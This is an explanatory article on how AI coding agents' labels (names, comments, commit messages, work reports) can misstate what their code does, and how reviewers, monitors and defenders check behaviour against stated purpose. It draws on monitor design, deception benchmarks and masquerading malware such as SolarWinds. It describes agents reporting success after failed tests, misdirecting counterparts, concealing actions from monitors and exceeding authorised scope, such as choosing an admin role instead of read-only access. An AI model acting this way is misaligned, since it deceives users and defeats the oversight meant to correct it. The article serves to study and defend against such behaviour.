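# Misleading names and metadata in code written by AI agents, and how to check behaviour against stated purpose

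## What labels are and who relies on them

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and returns a finished change. It also writes much of the text that other people use to judge its code, including the names of files and functions, the comments, the description of the change and the closing message to the user. A *label* is any such name or text that describes what a piece of code or an action is for. *Behaviour* is what the code or action does when it runs, meaning the files it changes, the data it reads, the network connections it makes and the programs it starts. Together, the labels on a piece of code give its *stated purpose*. A *mismatch* is any difference between stated purpose and behaviour, whatever the cause.

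Programmers have always left stale comments and badly chosen names in their code. AI agents now write a growing share of code, including its names and comments. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of projects on GitHub showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. That figure is over a year old, and adoption was rising steeply at the time.

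### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness* turns it into an agent: this is the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions the model requests and can record their effects. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The most important tool is usually a shell, which runs commands on the computer.
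2. The model generates a response. This is either a message to the user or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a particular command.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it (asking the user first, if the settings require that) and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and repeats this until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

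One pass through the loop can involve hundreds of tool calls, and it always ends with a message summarizing the work, which is the agent's *work report*. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". If the file exists, it is because the harness carried out a tool call. The report is text the model generates, and no step in the loop checks it against the file. The model normally has the relevant tool outputs in its prompt when it writes the report, so it has the information it needs to be accurate. This is less certain in a long session, because Codex replaces the accumulated conversation with a shorter version once it grows past a set length.

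The finished change then has to reach other people. Most projects keep their history in Git, a version-control program that can calculate the *diff*, the exact lines a change adds and removes. A *commit* records a change in that history, along with a *commit message* written by its author. A *pull request* proposes merging commits into a project, with a title and description written by the proposer. Robbes and colleagues found that agents often write the commit message themselves instead of asking the user, and that some also open the pull request and summarise their own work in it. A reviewer may therefore be looking at a diff and three or four descriptions of it that all came from one model.

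### Who reads the labels, and what a machine checks

Git works out the diff from the files themselves. The labels around it are mostly free text.

| Label | Who reads it | What a machine normally checks |
|---|---|---|
| Function and variable names | Developers, reviewers, later agents | That each name refers to something; sometimes its style |
| File names | The same people, and tools that pick files by name | That the file is where other code looks for it |
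| Comments | Developers, reviewers, later agents | Nothing |
| Process names (what a running program is called in the system's list) | Administrators, security tools | Nothing about their meaning |
| Commit message | Reviewers, anyone reading the history | That it is not empty |
| Author name and date of a commit | Reviewers, auditors | Format only |
| Pull request title and description | Human and model reviewers | Nothing about their truth |
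| Log entries that a program or agent writes about itself | Operators, auditors | Format, at most |
| Work report | The user who set the task | Nothing |

Short labels appear in more places than long ones. Git's manual recommends starting a commit message with a line of at most 50 characters. Git uses that line as the commit's title everywhere, including as the subject line when it turns a commit into an email. Someone skimming a project's history may read only this title.

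### What the computer ignores

Here is a harmless function in the programming language Python:

```python
def compute_max(numbers):
    # Return the largest number in the list.
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total
```

The name and the comment both describe a function that returns the largest number in a list, but the code returns the sum. Given the list 3, 5, 2, it returns 10. Python runs it without an error because the comment has no effect on the calculation and the name only lets other code find the function. Running the function on a few inputs can expose the mismatch, but a test that used only a list containing the single number 5 would pass, because the sum and the maximum are the same.

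If you rename `compute_max` to `compute_sum` here and in every place that calls it, the program still does exactly the same thing, but missing one call would break it. Researchers find this kind of change, called a *behaviour-preserving renaming*, useful because it changes what a reader is told without changing what the computer does. Tools do act on some names, though. Many test runners find tests by looking for functions whose names begin with `test`. According to GitHub, its Copilot code review, which uses a language model to comment on pull requests, skips dependency lists, log files and SVG images. A project that relies on it needs some other check for those files.

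### Author names and dates

The person or agent making a commit supplies the author's name, email address and date attached to it, though these look like facts the system recorded. According to the manual, Git reads all three from settings the committer controls, and the committer can override them for a single commit. Git requires no particular form for the name, which "has no effect on authentication".

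GitHub displays a user's profile beside a commit if the email address in the commit matches one on that user's account. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* adds that a link to the wrong user does not give that user access to the project. Access depends on logging in, whereas whoever creates a commit can set its author line. An auditor who needs to know where a change came from should start with the hosting site's record of which account uploaded it, or with a cryptographic signature. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced such signatures for its agent.

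The same caution applies to authorship labels, because a human name on a commit is weak evidence that a human wrote the code. Copilot's agent names itself as author and the person who set the task as co-author, and GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes a link in each commit message to the session log. Other agents add a co-author line. But these are conventions, and users can switch some of them off. Robbes and colleagues found projects whose standing instructions forbid the agent to put its name on commits. More than 40% of the projects in which they found signs of agents had no such sign in any commit. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it, so this figure doesn't show how much agent-written code is unmarked.

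### Three kinds of monitor

A *monitor* judges code or actions as the agent produces them, while an *audit* examines code, records and effects afterwards. Monitors can be people, fixed rules or language models, and the information they receive varies a good deal.

A human reviewer usually sees a pull request's title and description first, then the diff. During a session, the same person may also get prompts asking permission to run specific commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is little evidence of careless review. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands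 overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The danger of those commands was visible in the text on the screen, with no false label to disguise it. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. Still, someone who approves an openly dangerous command seems unlikely to check a plausible description against a long diff. The same source reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people scrutinise the stated purpose but pay much less attention to the individual actions that follow.

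A persuasive comment can't sway a fixed rule, which matches patterns and doesn't weigh explanations. Copilot's cloud agent, for instance, automatically scans its new code. GitHub's *Application card* lists the scans as CodeQL (an analysis that looks for security flaws), a search for exposed passwords and keys, and a check of the outside packages the code depends on. But a rule can depend on a label without anyone intending it. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 43% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a standing permission for any command that starts with `python` or the name of a similar interpreter. The word `python` identifies the software that will run a program, not what the program does. Anthropic regards such permissions as practically equivalent to allowing everything.

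Language-model monitors can read both the code and its descriptions, so their designers must decide which descriptions to show them. Copilot code review receives the code changes with the pull request's title and body, and can consult the rest of the project. GitHub recommends a human review as well, although projects can choose to let Copilot's approval count like a human reviewer's.

Anthropic took the opposite approach with the monitor behind auto mode, the setting in which a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own prose, the descriptions attached to its tool calls and the tool outputs. This is meant to stop the agent from talking the monitor into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, restoring the agent's messages and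 the tool outputs made the monitor worse at catching actions that exceeded what users had authorised. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The monitor therefore receives the user's account of the purpose but not the agent's. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. The full system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. The miss rate is rough because it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but misclassified something in the session as consent.

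Whether a monitor should see the agent's description of its code depends on the monitor's job. It needs the description to detect mismatches between the stated purpose and what the code does, although the description can also mislead it. A monitor that only blocks dangerous actions doesn't need the description.

### Four causes of a mismatch

A monitor can block a harmful action without determining why the agent attempted it. An audit usually has to determine the reason, since a stale comment and an attempt to hide something call for different responses. The function `compute_max` could have come about in at least four ways.

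The most mundane explanation is carelessness. Perhaps the function used to return the largest number, and an agent that needed a total rewrote the body without updating the name or comment. If so, the project's history would contain an earlier commit where the name and behaviour agree, and a later diff that changes only the body.

A model can also make a false statement without any strategy behind it, such as when it writes an incorrect comment about a function it never ran. Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucination. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes hallucination from deception by whether the behaviour is strategic, and treats failures that come from limited ability as a third category. One sign of hallucination is a session record showing that the agent had seen nothing to contradict the claim when it made it.

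When an agent overstates its success, the record might show it testing the function on 3, 5, 2, getting 10 where it expected 5, and reporting that everything works. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, gives criteria for such cases. Outsiders must be able to verify the fact at issue, and the agent must have received the contrary evidence. Its report must contradict or omit the fact in a way that could mislead the recipient's next decision. Finally, the evaluator must have ruled out ordinary coding errors, infrastructure failures and honest disclosure. Under these criteria, reporting success after seeing a test fail is deception, but a failing test alone is not. To apply them, the evaluator reconstructs what the agent knew when it wrote the report, then compares each claim with that knowledge and with the final state of the files.

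*DecepEval* reasonably calls this deception, but its criteria establish only what the agent had seen, not what it was trying to achieve. *Concealment* is a narrower term for a mismatch produced to keep someone from noticing the behaviour. Showing concealment requires evidence of that aim. For example, the agent might state the aim in its written reasoning, its labels might be inaccurate only where a monitor reads them, or it might have taken steps, such as deleting a record, that did nothing for the task. Even then, the aim may be someone else's, because an outsider can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

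Checking whether each sentence is true won't find every case of concealment, either. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents on a staffing exercise that involved no coding. Of 135 agents that pursued one of the goals under study, 41 made false claims. Another 66 misdirected their counterpart without stating any specific falsehood, for example by giving a presentable reason instead of the real one. These agents often described their own conduct as honest. A similar commit message would accurately describe nine of the ten things a change does and omit the tenth.

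Most of this evidence is missing from the commit. Robbes and colleagues point out that a commit shows only the finished output, usually without the original request or any sign of how closely a person supervised the work. The session record fills some of the gap. GitHub says Copilot's logs show the tools the agent used and its reasoning. The record of tool use deserves more trust, because the harness can log each call as it happens, whereas the reasoning is more text from the model.

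How far that text reveals what a model believes is an open problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that training can condition a model to output a falsehood that has little to do with its beliefs, much as a stick insect deceives predators without having beliefs about twigs. It suggests checking whether an apparent belief persists across contexts. An auditor can rarely do that for a single commit, but can much more often establish that the failing test result was in the prompt when the agent reported success.

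## What a label is worth as evidence

Suppose an agent describes a change as "routine". A reviewer who can't tell what the agent believed can still ask how much the word should alter their opinion of the change. That depends on how often harmful changes are described as routine compared with harmless ones. If the rates are the same, the word is not evidence about harm.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the model, a sender tells a receiver about something only the sender knows, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that messages can carry more information when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more alike.

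Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. An employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give her the one that suits her. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim high ability and the employer will learn nothing from her claim.

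A pull request resembles the second case if its author wants approval whatever the code does. Wolitzky (2024) lists this among the games in which no message is informative (*Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course). An agent that only wants the code to work is closer to the first case. The reviewer doesn't know which kind of author they have, and both kinds can write the same words.

When the conflict is only partial, a vague message can be believable where a precise one isn't. As an invented example, suppose that changes have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent knows the score, the reviewer has to estimate it, and the agent would like the estimate to be too high by *b* = 0.1. If the reviewer believed exact scores, the agent would add 0.1 to each of them, so the reviewer can't believe them. Two coarse messages can still work. In Wolitzky's version of the model, where each side's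 loss grows with the square of the error, the boundaries between messages satisfy

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

With ends at 0 and 1, the only boundary that fits is 0.3. Below it, the agent sends "check this carefully" and the reviewer estimates 0.15, the middle of that range. Above it, the agent sends "looks fine" and the reviewer estimates 0.65. An agent whose change scores 0.29 would like an estimate of 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does best by honestly sending "check this carefully". Once *b* reaches 0.25, no boundary fits and the messages carry no information. If this carries over to real agents, a simple flag for security review might deserve more trust than a risk score to two decimal places.

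*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested this behaviour in language models playing job applicants, insurance claimants and used-car sellers. One model, the sender, described a list of attributes, and a second, the receiver, estimated their true values but could check only half of them. The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models. With no checks and no penalty for making claims, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, fabrication largely stopped, but the sender began to leave out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none.

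The game gave senders a reason to persuade, so the experiment isn't evidence that coding agents have such a reason. It does suggest that if each statement were checked, an author who wanted to persuade would be more likely to leave things out.

Labels differ from pure cheap talk because a reader can often check them. Wolitzky points out that in cheap talk the sender can send any message regardless of the facts, whereas with verifiable information the facts limit which messages the sender can choose. An agent whose test failed can write "all tests pass" in its work report, but it can't get a properly protected test harness to record a pass for that run.

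A track record can also make a message credible, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. An organisation could compare an agent's past commit messages with its diffs. Accurate messages on harmless work would suggest that the agent isn't careless, but they would be weaker evidence that it would be honest on the rare occasion when it had something to gain by misleading.

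### How far a label should move a reviewer

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this. All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that 1 change in 1,000 is harmful, and that authors describe 60% of harmless changes and 90% of harmful ones as "routine". Suppose also that a check for mismatches flags 2% of harmless changes and 50% of harmful ones. Out of 100,000 changes:

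| Changes | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.10% |
| Described as "routine" | 90 | 59,940 | 0.15% |
| Flagged for a mismatch | 50 | 1,998 | 2.4% |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,902 | 0.05% |

The word "routine" slightly raises the probability that a change is harmful, because harmful changes are 1.5 times as likely as harmless ones to have the label (90% against 60%). A mismatch raises it much more, because harmful changes are 25 times as likely to have one (50% against 2%). If the two kinds of evidence are independent, a change with both has a 3.6% chance of being harmful. They may well not be independent, since a word as vague as "routine" gives a checker little to compare with the code.

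Even so, about 40 of every 41 flagged changes are harmless. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer intrusion alarms. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, twenty of them from two intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

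His main conclusion was that false alarms limit such a system much more than missed attacks do, and the same is true in the invented example. If the mismatch check caught all the harmful changes instead of half of them, the share of flagged changes that are harmful would rise only from 2.4% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise that share to 20%. Much of the work of building a useful check is therefore recognising stale comments and other innocent mismatches.

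The result also depends heavily on the starting rate. If 2% of changes were harmful, about a third of the flagged ones would be. The 1 in 1,000 rate in the example is only illustrative. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overstatement of success in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection, which suggests that some kinds of misconduct are much more common than the example assumes. That figure can't be used directly in the table, because it is a rate per session and because overstating success is itself a mismatch.

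A check like this is better for choosing what to examine more closely than for reaching a final judgment. Anthropic built its auto mode monitor in two stages for a similar reason. The first stage is fast and deliberately tuned to over-flag, and on its own would block 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage reasons at more length about the flagged actions and removes most of these false alarms, but it also raises the miss rate from 6.6% for the first stage alone to 17% for the full system.

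### The case for keeping labels

Although reassuring words are worth little as evidence, a reviewer who ignores them and judges only what the code does often can't tell whether an action is appropriate. Deleting a folder of old files is right in a clean-up but alarming in a change that is supposed to fix a spelling mistake.

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested this with an agent that handled files and email. In their system, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules for that one task, using only information the developer trusts. An ordinary program then checks each action against the rules. For a request to answer urgent work emails, for example, the rules let the agent send mail to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject line and forbid it from deleting anything.

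They compared these purpose-specific rules with fixed ones on 20 tasks. Fixed rules that blocked every change to files or mail were safe, but the agent completed no tasks. It completed 12.2 on average under fixed rules that allowed everything except deletion, and 12.0 under the purpose-specific rules. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. The purpose-specific rules allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, while the looser fixed rules allowed it in the other tasks too. This was a small prototype with one planted email and tasks that the researchers wrote, but it's hard to see how any rule that ignored the purpose could have allowed forwarding for that one task and blocked it for the others.

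In an example from Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Granting such a role can be legitimate, but the monitor could identify it as wrong here because the employee had asked for much less access.

In both examples the standard came from the user, which is safer than taking it from the agent. But turning a request into rules isn't reliable. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) compared the rules that a language model wrote on repeated attempts, with its randomness set to zero. Their average similarity was only about 0.76, where 1 means identical.

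The agent's own label is still useful because it is often more specific than the request. A user may ask the agent to fix "the invoice bug", and the agent's commit message may read "correct the date format on invoices". From that message, a reviewer knows roughly which files should change and that there should be no new network connections. The label is best treated as a claim to test. The reviewer can take it literally, work out what the code would do if it were true, and check whether the code does that. Farrell and Rabin describe something similar in conversation, where listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" The order of reading also matters, because a description can sway a reviewer who reads it before forming a view of the code.

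### Ruling out a purpose

In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) studied what counts as violating a purpose requirement, such as a rule that hospital staff may use medical records only for certain purposes. In their example, a physician sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that he owns. He says it was for a diagnosis, but the auditor suspects it was for profit. The action fits both explanations, so the auditor can't tell which is true by observing it.

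The auditor can sometimes show that the stated purpose is false, however. Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. Their method, in outline, is:

1. List the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, and the likely results of each action.
2. Score every action in every situation by how well it serves the stated purpose.
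3. Find the plans with the best expected total score, and throw out any that include actions which add nothing.
4. Compare these plans with the log. If none of them could have produced it, the stated purpose doesn't explain what the person did.

If the physician had sent the record before taking the X-ray, for instance, the practice would have had nothing to analyse, and the transfer couldn't have been for treatment. If the X-ray had already made the diagnosis obvious, sending it would have added nothing. But an action can serve a purpose without being strictly necessary. When a physician must consult one of two equally good specialists, neither specialist in particular is necessary, but consulting one is still part of reaching a diagnosis.

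Nobody is likely to build this full model for an ordinary pull request, but the check for actions that add nothing to the stated purpose is easy to reuse. Suppose the change that corrects invoice dates also uploads customer records. The dates would still be right without the upload, so correcting them can't be the reason for it. The reviewer still doesn't know the actual reason. The upload might be left over from another task, and programmers often do unnecessary but harmless things, such as tidying a nearby function. Passing the check is also weak evidence, because one action can serve two purposes, just as the physician's referral might both help the patient and make the physician money.

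### What no checker can guarantee

No program can correctly determine, for every piece of code, whether that code behaves as its label describes. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no question about what programs do when they run, unless the answer is the same for every program.

To see why, take the question "Does this program ever upload a file?" Pick any calculation that doesn't upload anything itself, and add a line after it that does. The new program uploads a file only if the calculation finishes. A perfect upload checker would therefore also reveal whether any given calculation ever finishes, and mathematicians had already proved that no program can do this in every case. (Strictly, the proof concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Real ones are finite, but have far too many possible states to check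 one by one.)

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from answering the question for a particular program, and most everyday code is much simpler than the awkward cases in the proof. A tool can also err consistently in one direction, either by flagging every program that might upload a file, which produces false alarms, or by flagging only those that certainly do, which produces misses. Tools that compare an app's description with its code have to make the same choice. Alternatively, the harness can block network access, so that the upload fails whatever the code contains.

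A single run is enough to show a mismatch if the invoice program contacts an unknown server. Even a hundred clean runs don't rule one out, because code can behave differently on other inputs, dates or machines. A careful tester would therefore report "no mismatch found in these runs" and state what the runs covered.

### Purposes too broad to fail

All of this assumes that the label is precise enough to be wrong. Rice's theorem concerns exact properties, such as whether a program uploads a file. "Routine maintenance" isn't exact, so somebody has to decide what maintenance includes before anyone can test it. Tschantz and colleagues quote a bank's policy that lets employees see customer information "for business purposes only", which an employee could probably say of almost anything they did.

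User requests can be just as loose. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another case, the monitor wrongly took the request "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history. Neither action clearly falls outside the wording of the request, so a simple comparison of action and request might find no mismatch.

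Vague labels lower the 50% in the earlier table, since the check catches fewer harmful changes when the label gives them less to contradict. Authors may be vague because they are hiding something or because they are in a hurry, so vagueness is poor evidence of concealment. When a label is vague, a reviewer can record the purpose as untested and ask for a narrower one that names the files, data and outside connections involved. Anthropic's monitor is stricter. It treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, and it should block an irreversible action that rests on a vague request.

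Narrow purposes also rule out some legitimate steps, because nobody can list every step of a task in advance. With no rules, Tsai and Bagdasarian's agent completed 14.0 of the 20 tasks, two more than with the purpose-specific rules. Those rules blocked some harmless steps, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the agent couldn't find another way to continue.

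## Malware disguised as ordinary software

The harmful changes in the earlier table were invented. Real examples of disguised malware come mostly from incident responders, the specialists who investigate break-ins to computer systems. They often find malware with the name, location or icon of an ordinary file.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do. Its entry T1036, *Masquerading* (2017), defines masquerading as manipulating an object's name or location to evade defences and observation. The object itself can be legitimate. For example, one group renamed a copy of WinRAR, an ordinary file-compression program, to avoid detection. Because the definition includes the aim of evading notice, a file that is merely badly named doesn't count.

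### The recorded disguises

The entry has twelve sub-techniques, each with its own page. MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* (2020) covers trusted names and locations. A second page with the same title and year covers scheduled tasks and background services, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* (2024) covers account names. The examples in the table below come from these three pages and the main entry. The last column gives a check that could expose each disguise.

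| False label | Recorded example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| File name | Malware saved as `svchost.exe`, a Windows system program, in a user's own folder | The real program's location |
| File type | A program named `compareForfor.jpg` | The file's contents |
| Icon | A malware downloader with the Microsoft Word icon | The file's actual type |
| Process name | A process renamed `[kworker:0/1]`, like part of the Linux kernel | Whether a program file on disk lies behind it |
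| Service description | "Microsoft Network Realtime Inspection Service", said to guard against attempts to change the time | The program that the service starts |
| Account name | New accounts named `help` and `DefaultAccount` | Who created the account, and why |
| Commit metadata | Commits with an author name, email address and timestamps copied from elsewhere | The hosting site's upload record, or a signature |

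Some false names are slight misspellings of real ones, such as `svchosst`, and a rule that looks for small spelling differences can find them. MITRE ATT&CK attributes the commit example to TeamPCP, a group that attacked widely used software packages in 2026. Attackers have sometimes used false names inside the code as well as on the file. The same MITRE page lists malware with functions named `StartUserModeBrowserInjection` and `StopUserModeBrowserInjection`, apparently to imitate a component of the Chrome browser.

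### What the catalogue can't measure

The catalogue is good evidence that these disguises exist, but not of how common they are. In a 2020 account of its methods, MITRE says the catalogue draws largely on publicly reported incidents involving suspected advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled groups that try to stay inside a network for a long time. It adds that victims and investigators never publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. The catalogue also leaves out any disguises that nobody has noticed.

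The lists of examples don't count incidents either. Each line links one group, campaign or piece of malware to a technique, so a group gets one line whether it used a false name once or a thousand times. The page on trusted names and locations lists more than 200 examples and the page on account names lists seven. These totals are a poor measure of how common each technique is, because MITRE created the account page four years later and investigators may write about file names more often.

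Incident response companies can get closer to a rate because they know how many cases they investigated. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the share of its 2025 investigations in which each technique appeared. The tenth most common technique appeared in 23.8% of investigations, and masquerading is not in the top ten, so Mandiant recorded it in less than a quarter of them. However, the investigations cover only organisations that had found a problem and called in Mandiant.

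More data doesn't necessarily solve this. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense analysed over a million security events from several companies. It warns that changes over time may reflect better detection of a technique instead of greater use. Software generated most of the labels without human review, and two analysts can classify the same event differently.

### Checking a process called svchost.exe

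Windows runs many of its background services inside copies of a program called `svchost.exe`. Several copies are usually running at once, so one more in the list of processes attracts little attention. Red Canary's *Match Legitimate Name or Location* (2022) reports that `svchost.exe` was one of the two system programs malware most often imitated in the security company's 2021 data.

Red Canary also publishes a harmless test that creates a program with the same name, which only prints "tweet, tweet". Defenders then check whether their monitoring detected it. The table compares that program with the real one.

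| Property | Real `svchost.exe` | Test program |
|---|---|---|
| Path | `C:\Windows\System32` | `C:\Windows\Temp` |
| Digital signature | Microsoft's | None |
| File hash | On a list of known Windows files | Not on the list |
| Parent process | `services.exe`, the Windows service manager | The command shell that ran the test |
| Command line | Contains the option `-k` | No `-k` |

A defender could work through these checks as follows:

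1. **Find the full path.** Windows can log it whenever a process starts. A copy in the wrong folder is suspicious, but the right folder isn't proof of innocence, because an intruder with administrator rights can write to system folders too.
2. **Verify the signature.** A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Altering the file afterwards invalidates the signature. The defender also needs to check whose signature it is, since a valid one from an unknown company doesn't make a file part of Windows.
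3. **Compare the hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and even a tiny edit produces a different one. Windows updates also change it, so the defender needs a current list of known-good hashes. A missing hash may only mean that the list is out of date.
4. **Look at the parent process and command line.** The operating system records which process started this one. If a command shell started the real `svchost.exe` without its usual options, the file is authentic but somebody is using it in an unusual way.

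Red Canary also recommends comparing the file's current name with the internal name that its developer embedded in it. This works well on renamed tools. For example, a process called `notepad.exe` with the internal name `rclone` is really a program for copying files to online storage. But whoever builds the file chooses the internal name, and MITRE ATT&CK records malware that copied the version information of real Realtek and Nvidia components. The signature and hash are harder to fake because they depend on the whole file.

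Defenders can also start with the behaviour and check the name afterwards. Ngrok is a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, and Red Canary has seen attackers rename its program `sysmon.exe`, after a Microsoft monitoring tool. The suggested check lists every process that contacts Ngrok's servers, then removes web browsers and processes named `ngrok.exe`. Anything left needs an explanation, and the defender doesn't have to guess which false name an attacker will choose.

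### MITRE's detection strategy and its settings

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Masquerading via Legitimate Resource Name or Location* (DET0347, 2025) turns comparisons like these into five rules, one for each type of system. The Windows rule looks for processes with a trusted name or location whose metadata, hash or parent process doesn't fit. It needs log entries for each process that starts and each file that a program creates.

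The rules are templates, and the defender has to supply the facts about what is normal:

| System | Settings the defender supplies |
|---|---|
| Windows | Trusted folders; how long a process must have been around to count as familiar (for example, 30 days) |
| Linux | Folders to watch; how soon to check a new file's hash (for example, within 5 minutes) |
| macOS | Expected application names and paths; whether to require Apple's signature in trusted folders |
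| Containers (isolated packages of software) | Reserved groups of workloads; hashes of approved packages |
| ESXi (software that runs virtual machines) | Known-good files and their paths; when an unfamiliar service should raise an alert |

Mistakes in these settings can hide an attack. If malware was already running when the defender recorded the machine's normal state, it becomes part of the baseline. Under a 30-day rule, a hostile process that goes unnoticed for a month starts to count as familiar. A baseline from a fresh installation is safer, though it soon goes out of date as people install and update software.

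Prevention can reduce the number of cases the rules need to catch. For false file names, MITRE recommends requiring signed programs, restricting who can write to system folders, and using something other than file names to decide which programs may run. For false accounts, it suggests auditing whether each account has a defined purpose. It offers less for disguised tasks and services, which preventive controls can't easily stop because attackers are using normal features of the system.

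### Harmless programs that look disguised

Red Canary traces many of its false alarms to poor assumptions about what is normal. It has seen ordinary software packages ship with their own copies of Windows system programs and run them from unusual folders. Some legitimate programs have generic names such as `services.exe`, which is also the name of the Windows service manager. In organisations with many developers, browsers often connect to Ngrok. A developer may also run Python from a folder in their home directory, where a strict path rule would flag it.

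As with the mismatch check in the earlier example, even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Red Canary advises studying the environment before switching a rule on, and starting with programs whose behaviour varies little. `svchost.exe` is suitable because it has few legitimate locations and options. Python would be a poor choice because it normally runs different programs from different places.

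Adding an exception to a detection rule for each false alarm reduces unnecessary alerts but also gives malware a way to avoid detection. Exempting one known file by its hash is much safer than exempting every file with the same name or in the same folder.

### SolarWinds

The comparisons so far assume that the defender has a trustworthy copy to compare with. In 2020, intruders got around such comparisons by tampering with the official copy of Orion, network monitoring software that the American company SolarWinds sold to businesses and governments. The security company FireEye revealed in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) that Orion updates contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to control a computer. FireEye named the backdoor SUNBURST.

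Almost everything a customer could easily check looked normal. Customers downloaded the update from SolarWinds' website as a standard Windows installer file. The altered component carried a valid SolarWinds signature from 24 March 2020, and Orion's own program loaded it. The *Malware Analysis Report* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also found that a legitimate SolarWinds installer put the component in place. The component's path, signature and parent process were therefore correct, and its hash would have matched the copy on the company's website.

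The labels inside the component were also false. The backdoor was in code named `OrionImprovementBusinessLayer`, and it disguised its network traffic as the Orion Improvement Program, a real SolarWinds feature. FireEye found fake variable names too. The backdoor waited about two weeks before acting and stopped if it detected certain security tools, so a short test run, or a longer one on a machine running those tools, might have shown nothing malicious.

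The code did contain a mismatch, however, because the routine that started the backdoor belonged to Orion's inventory feature, which FireEye calls "logically unrelated". A reviewer who asked what this call added to an inventory update would have had good reason to investigate. But reviewing SolarWinds' saved source code might not have been enough. According to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*, the company and its investigators established that the backdoor entered during the build process, which turns source code into a finished product. Comparing that product with a separate build of the reviewed source, made on a machine the intruders didn't control, could have exposed the difference.

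The malware on the build system was disguised too. According to MITRE ATT&CK, its file was called `taskhostsvc.exe`, which resembles a Windows system name, and its log had a name that suggested VMware, a maker of virtual machine software.

FireEye's advice to other victims concentrated on what the backdoor and the intruders did:

- After its waiting period, the backdoor looked up addresses under `avsvmcloud.com`. A customer could search network records for that domain whatever the component was called.
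- The intruders gave their own servers the same names as computers inside the victim's network. Those names also appeared in certificates visible to public internet scans, so an organisation could search for its own computer names at addresses it didn't own.
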